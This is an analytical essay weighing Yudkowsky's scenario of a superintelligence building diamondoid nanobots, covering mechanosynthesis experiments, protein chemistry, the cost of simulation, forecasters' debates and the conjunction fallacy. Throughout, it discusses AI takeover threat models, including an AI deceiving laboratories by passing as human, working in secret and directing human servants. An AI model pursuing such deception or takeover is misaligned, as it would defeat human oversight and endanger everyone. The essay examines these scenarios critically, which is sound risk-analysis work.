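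Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in May 2026, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, that they had used these molecules to put carbon at chosen spots on a silicon surface. A layer of hydrogen keeps the surface from reacting, so they first removed two hydrogen atoms at the chosen spot. They knocked the iodine off a tool molecule, lined it up with the bare spot and turned the voltage off, so that only mechanical movement could drive the reaction. Then they brought the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and took an image after each step. When they drew the tool back, its bond to the carbon usually broke and the carbon stayed on the silicon.

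Placing a pair of carbon atoms worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team put a second pair beside the first in 71 of 73 attempts. They could also join a new pair to an existing one, making a chain of four carbon atoms (45 of 49), and then make a second chain next to it (27 of 32). They arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

These are impressive results for single reactions, but a machine would need a great many reactions in a row. The chance of completing all four steps without a mistake is

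0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70,

and those four steps place eight atoms. At 93 per cent a step, a run of 100 steps would succeed about once in 900 attempts. A part that needed a million steps would have an even chance of being perfect only if the failure rate fell to about one in 1.4 million. A working factory would therefore need much better reactions, a way to find and fix errors, or designs that tolerate some.

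In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, without the layer of hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The tool must hold the carbon firmly enough to carry it but loosely enough to release it, and by the team's calculation, the carbon's bond to the tool and its new bond to the silicon differ by only 0.03 eV out of about 5.2 eV. The team then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened its hold by about 0.3 eV, and shortened its legs. The new tool kept its carbon and removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. By choosing the tool and preparing the surface, chemists can now largely decide which bond breaks. The team also used the tool to pick up a stray silicon atom left behind by an earlier step,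 which is a simple form of error correction.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account of the experiments, argues that Drexler always agreed nanofactories would need many reactions, special tools and error correction, and that the old dispute was about whether physics and chemistry allow reliable mechanical control of reactions outside the watery environment of enzymes. On that question the CBN results count strongly against Smalley, because a dry tool with one point of contact, working in a vacuum, released its load more than nine times out of ten.

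Allis says that CBN has resolved a feasibility debate of more than three decades. That overstates the result if the debate was about nanofactories. The team used silicon, so the Nanofactory Collaboration's first goal, controlled mechanosynthesis on diamond, remains unmet. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 degrees above it (−196°C). Each tool molecule delivers one load, and then the researchers move on to a fresh one. Nobody has yet made a moving part, and Allis limits his suggestions for early uses, such as coatings for medical implants, to structures with "no moving parts".

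Outsiders also have limited means of checking the work. CBN hopes to sell the technology, and all the authors work or have worked there. The company keeps the data private, although it will consider requests from academics. The team identifies each product mainly by comparing its image with a simulated one. In July 2026 CBN scientists reported making the same carbon pairs by a different method, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene, a gas with two carbon atoms per molecule. That supports the identification, though it comes from the same company.

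Other laboratories are working at this scale too. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. The next section discusses how far AI could speed up the rest of the work.

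Even if someone built a working nanofactory, diamondoid bacteria would still be much harder to build. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagined a desktop machine supplied with electricity, cooling and simple raw materials such as natural gas or propane. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines and would be simpler and more efficient without them. Yudkowsky's bacteria would have to collect sunlight, extract carbon from the air, keep air and water away from their reactive tools and carry the instructions for copying themselves, all inside something the size of a cell. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but it is the hardest version of Drexler's idea.

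### "Static cling"

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins, not a microscope close to absolute zero, and uses them to build something stronger. Freitas and Merkle wanted to skip the protein stage and go directly to diamond. The 2026 results came from their direct route, so they are little help in deciding whether proteins could build diamond-like machinery.

Yudkowsky compares the forces that hold a protein in shape to static cling, and diamond's bonds are much stronger. In objecting to the comparison, titotal gave the following typical strengths for four kinds of bond, in approximate electronvolts per bond.

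| Bond | How it works | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent | Two atoms share electrons | Several eV |
| Ionic | One atom gives an electron to another, and the opposite charges attract | 1.8 to 15 eV |
| Hydrogen | A slightly positive hydrogen atom attracts a nearby atom such as oxygen | 0.1 eV |
| Van der Waals | Brief shifts in the electrons of neighbouring atoms attract each other | 0.004 to 0.04 eV |

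Yudkowsky's comparison refers to the last row. titotal pointed out that a protein's chain is entirely covalent. Hydrogen bonds hold the chain in folded sheets and spirals, and by titotal's rough count they make up a tenth of the bonds in a sheet. Larger folds depend on a mixture of forces, sometimes including covalent links between sulphur atoms. Keratin, the protein in horn and hair, has many of these links.

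In his defence about weakest links, Yudkowsky compared proteins to steel beams joined with sticky tape. titotal thought this comparison left out a useful property of proteins. Heat can break the weak bonds and unfold a protein, but the chain survives and often folds back into the same shape when it cools.

The computational protein engineer who thought Yudkowsky's analogy was fairly good based this view on an imagined protein-like molecule whose whole shape was fixed by covalent bonds. The engineer expected it to keep working over a much wider range of temperatures and in many liquids other than water, which is the advantage Yudkowsky is looking for. But the engineer would not have chosen van der Waals forces as the most important ones either, and thought the best single answer might be the tendency of some parts of the chain to avoid water.

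An organic chemist who checked titotal's essay criticised both titotal's bond count and Yudkowsky's picture of beams and tape. Counting bonds is misleading, the chemist said, because a long row of weak bonds can be stronger than one covalent chain. For example, a long enough strand of collagen will snap before it can be pulled out of its fibre. Similarly, enough tape along the whole length of two beams would hold them together very well.

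*re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, by the chemist and engineer who writes as bhauth, argues that the comparison confuses different kinds of strength. The abilities to resist pulling, crushing and sudden blows are separate properties, and in large objects they depend much more on how cracks spread than on the chemical bonds. Thin films of manufactured diamond broke under a pull of 230 to 410 megapascals, about the strength of ordinary structural steel or less. Large diamonds may be no stronger than good wood of the same weight. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which advocates nanofactories, agrees that pure diamond is brittle and expects its products to be more like composite materials.

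A reader of bhauth's post defended Yudkowsky, arguing that cracks weaken large objects, but a machine that placed every atom could build in a fine structure that stopped cracks from spreading, as spider silk does. The strength of the bonds would then set the limit. This seems right for objects built atom by atom, which are what Yudkowsky was talking about. Another reader asked why such strength would matter for taking over the world, since a solar collector on the ground works as well as one on a tall diamond stalk. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that hard machines could tear through human cells more easily than bacteria can. A commenter there pointed out that parasites can already get through flesh.

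bhauth's strongest objection concerns how anyone would make the material. Yudkowsky sees little reason to think that enzymes could not make diamond, and suspects that evolution never found the way because several mutations would have to occur at once. According to bhauth, the chemistry is the obstacle. Adding carbon to diamond requires fragments so reactive that an enzyme cannot keep them stable, and the hardest step is attaching a fourth carbon to an atom that already has three. Bones contain calcium phosphate because its ingredients dissolve in water and proteins can carry them around. A reader who knew the chemistry suggested that enzymes might build diamond a little at a time, as they build fats. After considering the fourth carbon, the same reader agreed that it would be very hard, though a few routes might exist.

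If bhauth is right, the proteins an AI ordered would have to make diamond indirectly, by first building machinery that could work without water and handle the reactive fragments. titotal doubted that a soft, wobbling protein would hold a tool more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope can, or stop two tools from sticking together. Defenders can answer that chemists once thought mechanosynthesis would not work, and were wrong about single reactions. But the CBN team controls those reactions with a very cold, very expensive instrument, so their success does not show that proteins could do the same in a test tube.

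### Are cells already close to the limit?

Some people think that even a perfect designer could not improve much on living cells. In one version of this argument on LessWrong, any tiny robot is limited by how densely it can store information and how little energy it can use to process it, and cells are already near the physical limits on both. On this view, any practical nanotechnology would look like advanced biotechnology.

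The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 0.018 eV at room temperature. Cells come close to this limit. DNA is also compact, since each base pair stores two bits in a few dozen atoms. A superintelligence could not get around Landauer's limit, so if information processing is what limits a small robot, a better design would gain little.

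Landauer's limit applies only to information processing, so it does not determine many of the properties that matter in a takeover, such as how hard a machine's shell can be, what temperatures it can survive or whether a human immune system would recognise it. A cell could process information as efficiently as physics allows and still be easy to kill with boiling water. A reader of bhauth's post accepted that bacteria may be close to several limits of this kind, but noted that something else could still out-compete them.

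Yudkowsky expects large improvements because, he argues, evolution can only change designs a little at a time, and each change has to be useful straight away. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which he says has evolved only three times that he knows of. bhauth lists several others, including molecular motors that rotate as they unwind or repair DNA, and argues that rotating parts are uncommon in cells because parts that move back and forth are usually smaller and easier to evolve. Evolution seems to produce better designs than Yudkowsky allows, which weakens one reason for expecting enormous improvements but does not rule them out.

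Richard Jones gave another reason for caution in his 2004 book *Soft Machines*. At the nanometre scale, heat constantly shakes everything, and things tend to stick to their neighbours. Cells use both effects, letting their parts drift until they meet and assemble themselves. Drexler's designs resist the shaking with stiff parts that go exactly where a program sends them. One commenter on titotal's essay pointed out that a design without that stiffness ends up close to biology, in which every step succeeds only some of the time and the cell needs extra machinery for repair and recycling. But stiff parts would be harder to recycle, because a cell can cut up a broken protein and reuse the pieces, while a broken diamond part would have to be taken apart atom by atom.

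### Possible, close and necessary

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that something better than a bacterium is possible in principle. titotal put the chance at above 95 per cent for a self-copying machine of any material that was more impressive than bacteria and viruses. A reader who thought the scenario plausible gave about the same figure for a general-purpose nanofactory of any material. They disagreed about diamond, where the reader said 80 per cent and titotal said between 0 and 10. titotal reasoned that a nanofactory needs every step to work, and some of the early steps already looked unpromising. The CBN results have since removed part of that worry, so a figure near zero is now hard to defend. They offer much less support for 80 per cent, because nobody has tried most of the later steps.

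No published result suggests that people are close to building such machines. CBN can place a few carbon atoms at a time, and a useful machine would need billions. Yudkowsky can accept this, because in his scenario a superintelligence does the work. A supporter of the scenario argued similarly in reply to titotal that human progress so far is weak evidence of what a million superintelligences could do in a few years.

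The general case for AI risk does not depend on diamond. Yudkowsky has pointed out that algae are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and an AI could try to redesign them without making carbon-carbon bonds by mechanical force. Living cells would give it machinery that grows on sunlight and air, but not obviously computers, because there is no known way to grow a modern chip.

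The story of a sudden takeover assumes that an AI can use nanotechnology to build something as good as today's chips without giant supply chains or long, expensive experiments. Another reader of bhauth's post argued that evidence for this is missing. On LessWrong, one commenter thought that if an AI had to rely on robots and ordinary factories, and was only slightly better than people, humanity might get two or three chances to correct a mistake instead of one.

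## Could an AI design them without years of experiments?

Defenders of the nanobot scenario can accept that human chemists are nowhere near building such machines, because they expect a superintelligence to do it. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky thought an AI might need about a week to go from custom proteins to working nanotechnology. Human researchers have spent more than twenty years getting a few individual reactions to work, and they lost much of that time to awkward surfaces, damaged microscope tips and other practical problems. An AI could finish in a week only if it could foresee nearly all such problems by reasoning alone.

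### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for some results. On their book's website, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. If thinking takes up a share f of a project, and an AI thinks k times faster than people, the project speeds up by a factor of

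1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If thinking were 90 per cent of the work in a ten-year project, an infinitely fast thinker would still need a year for the rest.

They reply that the amount of testing needed is not fixed. A better thinker might find the answer in old data or think of a quicker test. It might run many rough tests at once, or put several questions into one experiment and separate the results. It might also build something that would work whichever of its ten best guesses turned out to be right. People already adjust this way when tests are expensive. Software companies release unfinished programs and repair them later, but engineers work on a space probe for years before launch because they cannot easily fix it afterwards.

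People who think an AI could do this use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as their main historical example. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe the theory because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. Einstein got a great deal out of old data, though astronomers had spent generations recording Mercury's position. Nobody has similar records for the moving parts of a diamond-like machine, because nobody has made one.

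Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2008, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. A reader who quoted this in a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI called it overstated. The claim matters little for nanobots, because an AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics. It would still have to work out what those laws imply for a complicated machine.

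In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call nanotechnology "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and do not expect the testing to take long. They present this as their best guess and say their book's argument does not depend on it.

### What AlphaFold showed

Yudkowsky's best evidence for that guess is protein structure prediction. He recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence probably couldn't solve it. He himself thought it was the hardest step toward nanotechnology, because many weak forces act on a folding protein at once. He argued only that an AI could predict the structures of proteins chosen to be easy. AlphaFold 2, which was far from a superintelligence, later succeeded with natural proteins in general.

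Yudkowsky made this argument in reply to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 LessWrong post by dankrad. He said that dankrad's style of thinking would have led people in 2008 to dismiss AlphaFold 2 as "sheer wishful thinking".

AlphaFold 2 learned from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank instead of calculating all those forces. Laboratories have deposited structures there since the early 1970s, and it held around 194,000 by the early 2020s. AlphaFold 2 also compared each protein with related ones in other species. If two places in a chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch when the chain folds.

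Its success therefore gives some support to each side. An AI used existing data to find a shortcut where an exact calculation looked hopeless, as Yudkowsky says a superintelligence would. But the data came from half a century of laboratory work, and no equivalent collection exists for machines that put carbon atoms in place.

Critics also pointed to AlphaFold's limits. *Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post by a newcomer to the site, noted that the system gave one fixed shape for each protein, although proteins move, and that it could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules attached to them. One reader replied that AlphaFold was very new and would improve. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with each other, with DNA and with many small molecules.

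Yudkowsky's narrower argument has also held up well. An AI designing its own machine could avoid proteins whose shapes are hard to predict, which is easier than predicting the shape of every protein in nature. But besides having predictable shapes, the parts of a first nanofactory would have to move, react in the right order and release their products.

### The case for trial and error

*Contra EY*, a post by a newcomer, objects that Yudkowsky's scenario assumes an AI would need hardly any trial and error. An American fighter aircraft of the 1940s took 143 days to design and build, and Moderna made its first batch of Covid-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both projects relied on decades of earlier work. The first examples of a new technology took much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production began 23 years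 after that. Vaccines of Moderna's type took 36 years to get from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production. The post concludes that diamondoid bacteria would take 30 years or more however clever the AI was, because it would depend on human hands.

Much of that time was spent on mass production, which a self-copying machine would do for itself, so the Wright brothers' four years are a fairer comparison than the full 27. Inventors also had to wait for money, better materials or public interest. But the list contains only inventions that eventually worked. One reader agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error but expected it to be much faster than humans if people cooperated with it. The reader thought secrecy might slow it down badly.

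dankrad gave a reason why the testing might be unavoidable. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because every chip on it is well understood and behaves predictably. No such parts exist for nanomachines, so somebody would have to make them, see how they fail and report the details to the AI. The AI would also struggle to disguise this work, because unrelated experiments would not provide the data it needed.

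In dankrad's view, people could therefore choose to delay nanobots by years, and use the time to study AIs more capable than themselves and correct the AIs' goals. This assumes that people would recognise the purpose of the experiments, but they might agree to help if an AI openly asked for assistance with a medical project.

### What a simulation costs

An AI could avoid much of this if it could simulate the experiments. Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and electrons in a nanomachine, but using them exactly takes an absurd amount of computing. titotal, who does such simulations professionally, gave the example of table salt, whose smallest unit has 28 electrons. If a computer allows ten positions in each of three directions, each electron can be in 1,000 places. The exact equation has to cover every combination, which comes to

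1,000^28 = 10^84,

more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. titotal compared a fast one with a more accurate one, assuming that the fast method could handle 100 electrons in a minute on a 128-core supercomputer. The fast method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the accurate method's grows with the fourth power.

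| Electrons | Fast method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

titotal was estimating the band gap, a property of a material that matters for LEDs and transistors. The fast method often got it wrong by a factor of two or more. The accurate one missed by about 8 per cent even for diamond, which has a very simple structure.

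Several readers of dankrad's post thought a designer could get around this. An AI might find much better approximations, which it could check against published measurements. It would need the most demanding calculations only for the basic parts of its design, much as chip designers simulate a single transistor in detail and then treat it as a simple component in a larger circuit.

In recent experiments by CBN Nano Technologies, the two bonds competing for the carbon on bare silicon differed by only 0.03 eV, and approximate methods commonly err by more than that. The company got a predictable result by redesigning the tool to hold its carbon much more strongly. A designer can often avoid depending on such small differences by leaving a wide margin, but has to know which quantities need one.

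One reader made a similar point by quoting Drexler, who wrote that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. But in the same passage, Drexler says that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks. Their safety margins are reliable because someone has tested the steel.

titotal went through Yudkowsky's scenario step by step, asking whether an AI could get each step right within a few tries and with almost no experiments. titotal guessed that passing as human to a laboratory would be easy and that building the first nanofactory out of proteins probably would not. The chance that at least one step would need much more testing came out above 99 per cent. This was a personal guess, not a calculation. If it is right, the AI would need more time and make more mistakes, and every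 experiment would give people another chance to notice.

### Kokotajlo and titotal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought this kind of objection missed the important question. In September 2023, in the comments under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, he agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. If they needed ten years, he said, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

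He and titotal gave these probabilities, all of them for a general-purpose nanofactory or something similar.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is one made of diamond-like material possible in principle? | 80% | 0–10% |
| Is something of any material, well beyond ordinary life, possible in principle? | 95% | Above 95%, but perhaps only a little beyond |
| Will we actually see a very powerful one, of any material? | About 50% | No figure, but guessed not |
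| Will we see a diamond-like one? | About 5% | No figure |

Kokotajlo's estimates of 80 and 5 per cent are consistent because they answer different questions. He thought that even if diamond was the best material in theory, finding the best design might take thousands of times more research than finding one that was good enough. So although he was a leading defender of the scenario, he thought its most famous detail would probably be wrong.

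Kokotajlo imagined a galaxy of superintelligences with a million years to work. Both men agreed that they would succeed if nanobots were possible at all, which left the question of how much less would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the work would take clever ideas, experiments and computing power for simulations. He expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of ideas and was unsure which of the other two would run short. Since nobody knew how much was needed, he thought people should spread their guesses over many powers of ten. He argued that a million superintelligences had a fair chance of doing enough, because they could do far more research than humanity has done.

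titotal did not think that the galaxy could tell us much about Earth, where computing power, materials and laboratories are limited. An AI working in secret would face a dilemma. If it hired people, the research would go at human speed. If it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build that first, which would probably take more than a few years.

Kokotajlo answered that he had never said the work would be secret. He imagined "an obedient human nation of servants" acting as the AIs' hands, and thought they could build the laboratory in a year or two. titotal asked whether nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world, and added that AIs with some form of mind control would hardly need nanobots.

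They also disagreed about whether the million superintelligences would exist. Kokotajlo expected them by 2030. titotal thought this claim was wild and cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. titotal also doubted that so many AIs would cooperate without one betraying the others to people.

In another thread, Kokotajlo compared titotal to somebody in 1600 who thought flying machines were impossible because no engineer could build one. titotal replied that a person in 1600 who said flying machines were at least 100 years away would have been right. Kokotajlo answered that the world economy took about 600 years to double then and takes about 20 now. By that measure progress is roughly 30 times faster, so 100 years in 1600 would be about three years today. This conversion works only if individual inventions speed up as much as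 the whole economy does, which is doubtful. Scientists have worked on controlled nuclear fusion through decades of rapid growth without producing a commercial power station.

Kokotajlo and titotal never settled the question of timing. As titotal pointed out, nanotechnology would not help AIs take over if they could invent it only afterward. Kokotajlo had said he was not assuming that nanotechnology would come before a takeover.

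Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made up his 50 per cent, and suspected that titotal's figures were no better. Three years later there were still few estimates to replace them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that many people have studied how quickly AI might improve, but almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be for AI to develop particular technologies. It quotes Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally dramatic, within a year or two of starting work. Epoch considers very rapid improvement in AI "quite plausible" once AI research is fully automated, but does not know whether such inventions would follow as quickly.

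Epoch suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do, and working out the time and resources they would need. Starting with AIs that only match the best human experts would help, because if a billion of them could build nanofactories in a few years, cleverer ones could too. Theory can sometimes show that something is possible long before anybody builds it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, but engineers took another 41 years to get a rocket into space.

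### Designs that had to go to the laboratory

dankrad listed developments that would weaken the case against a one-shot design, including more flexible factories, better robots, more research on nanomachines and better biotechnology. Laboratories have since tested many designs made by AI, which gives some idea of how much thinking can replace testing today.

Antibodies are proteins that bind to a particular target. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* that its AI had designed antibodies for 52 targets. The company tested at most 20 designs per target. About 16 per cent of them bound to their target, over a hundred times the rate of earlier computer methods, and at least one design worked for half of the targets. The whole process took less than two weeks.

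This is a very large saving in laboratory work. But if every design had had an independent 16 per cent chance, 20 designs would have produced at least one success for about

1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 97 per cent

of the targets, not half. The failures must have clustered on certain targets. Ordering many designs at once, which is one of Yudkowsky and Soares's substitutes for repeated testing, helps less when the AI has misunderstood something that affects all of them. Gripping a target is also one of the simplest things a protein can do.

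Whole genomes are harder to design. King, Driscoll, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. That is remarkable, but the AI had learned from natural genomes, and the viruses relied on living bacteria to copy them, whereas Yudkowsky's machines would have to copy themselves.

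Laboratories are also becoming more automated. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that the AI model GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The AI tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of production by 40 per cent, though people still prepared and loaded the materials. It overcame the slowness of manual work mainly by running so many tests, which is one of the strategies Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so the result does not show that an AI could do without experiments.

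Searching existing data can be much quicker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its AI model Claude had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported in October that nobody yet knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Even if Claude deserves all the credit for finding the system, working out its function was a separate task.

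Biologists still have many such tasks to do. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* notes that hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, have unknown functions. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is optimistic about AI, as saying that experiments on cells and animals "are limited by the speed of the physical world". Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* objects to people crediting AI with a cancer vaccine that had already been in development for years when its first clinical trials began in September 2022. It mocks the reply that billions of superintelligences would make up for missing measurements by simulating the human body.

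*AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, suggests that ideas are already accumulating faster than researchers can test them. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. These are scientists' own impressions of much weaker AIs than Yudkowsky has in mind. A superintelligence might produce fewer bad ideas and so need fewer tests, but with current AI only a minority of the scientists reported a smaller backlog.

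### Why mathematics moved faster

An AI working on mathematics does not have to wait for a laboratory. It can try an idea, find out at once if it fails, and try another. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

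An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, titotal pointed out, while a good quantum chemistry simulation may take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. A real experiment also needs someone to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong, such as a colleague accidentally contaminating the samples.

The mathematical results support Kokotajlo's view that superintelligences would find clever ideas easy to come up with. They are much weaker evidence about the other two ingredients, since a proof can't show how a particular tool will behave on a dirty surface. Mathematical skill could still help with simulation, because finding a better approximation is partly a mathematical problem. An AI might greatly speed up the calculations that need the most computing power and test its method on materials that chemists have already measured. But some of those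 calculations may have no accurate shortcut, and then even a superintelligence would have to run the experiment.

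## Does a detailed scenario make the argument less probable?

titotal thought it more than 99 per cent likely that at least one step of the nanobot scenario would need far more testing than Yudkowsky allows. Anyone who agrees should expect the story, as he tells it, not to happen. Whether they should also worry less about AI depends on how the probability of a story relates to the probability of the general claim it illustrates.

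The relevant law is the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. An AI killing everyone with diamondoid bacteria is at most as likely as an AI killing everyone by any means, because the second possibility includes the first and may include other methods. Yet people often find the more detailed story easier to believe.

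### Linda and the invasion of Poland

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

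Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each statement matched the description. Linda does not sound like a bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist improves the match. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

They then tried several ways of making the rule more obvious.

| Task | People | Share who broke the rule |
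|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them with the first changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement on the scale | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

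The experiment closest to an AI takeover story involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

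No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. People who read a story about AI usually have no plainer version to compare it with either.

A more charitable explanation of the forecasters' answers is that those who read about Poland learned of a cause the others had overlooked, in which case the 0.14 per cent was too low. A concrete story can likewise show someone a way AI could hurt people when they had never thought of one. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by a lower-bound example. But they warned against using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

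### The argument over "and"

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig doubted that the errors came from faulty reasoning. Somebody who says "we invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might sound like a larger group than bank tellers alone. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test this together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the test, in which students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda would fit a description, and different groups were given different descriptions.

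In the first experiment, the students estimated about 25 bank tellers, but 40 "bank tellers and feminists" and 35 "bank tellers who are feminists". The last phrase can only mean women who are both, and even Kahneman had expected it to stop students from giving the narrower group a higher number. The students had also estimated the number of high school teachers. In the second experiment, the researchers dropped that question, and the effect appeared only with the phrase "bank tellers and feminists". In the third, they added five other groups and asked for a ranking first, and the effect appeared with a less ambiguous phrase too. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end.

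Later work has supported Kahneman on this point. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. They found the effect with Linda but not with a second character, James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording caused the effect. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characters, but not their errors in a game with known numbers of poker chips.

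The conjunction fallacy is real, but its size varies greatly with wording and setting, so nobody can say how much a vivid AI story inflates a reader's estimate. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, and said that their results did not measure how common it is in ordinary life.

### "How do we know this detail?"

Yudkowsky used this research to criticize other people's predictions. His 2007 essay *Burdensome Details*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes the forecasters' experiment and concludes that the word "and" should have alarmed them and led them to cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. In a companion essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

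In one example from *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky imagines somebody describing humanity's descent into nanotechnological warfare, in which China refuses to obey an international agreement and an arms race follows. He asks how the storyteller can know that it will be China. He wants readers to ask of each part of the story, "How do we know this detail?" Good evidence for one part, he says, does not support the rest.

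The same question applies to his own scenario, an early version of which he had written the year before. A reader can fairly ask why the machines should be diamond-like, why they should wait in people's bloodstreams, and why everyone should die within the same second. His lower-bound defence is a good answer as long as nothing else in his argument depends on these details.

A reader of his essay defended detailed stories in general. The reader wrote that most of them mean that something similar to the story will happen, and that many people cannot follow a general warning without an example. *Frankenstein*, for example, will never come true as written, but it explains the danger of reckless experiments better than an abstract statement would. The reader admitted that some people will mistake the invented details for the claim itself.

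Some critics make the opposite mistake and reject the general claim because one story is improbable. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but this is no reason to doubt that somebody will. Similarly, showing that diamondoid bacteria are very unlikely does not show that a superintelligence would fail. The critic would need reasons that also count against the other methods it might use.

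The lottery comparison favours the defenders, because a lottery is certain to have a winning number, but it is not certain that at least one takeover mechanism would work. Defenders often address this gap with a disjunctive argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because many separate routes lead to it.

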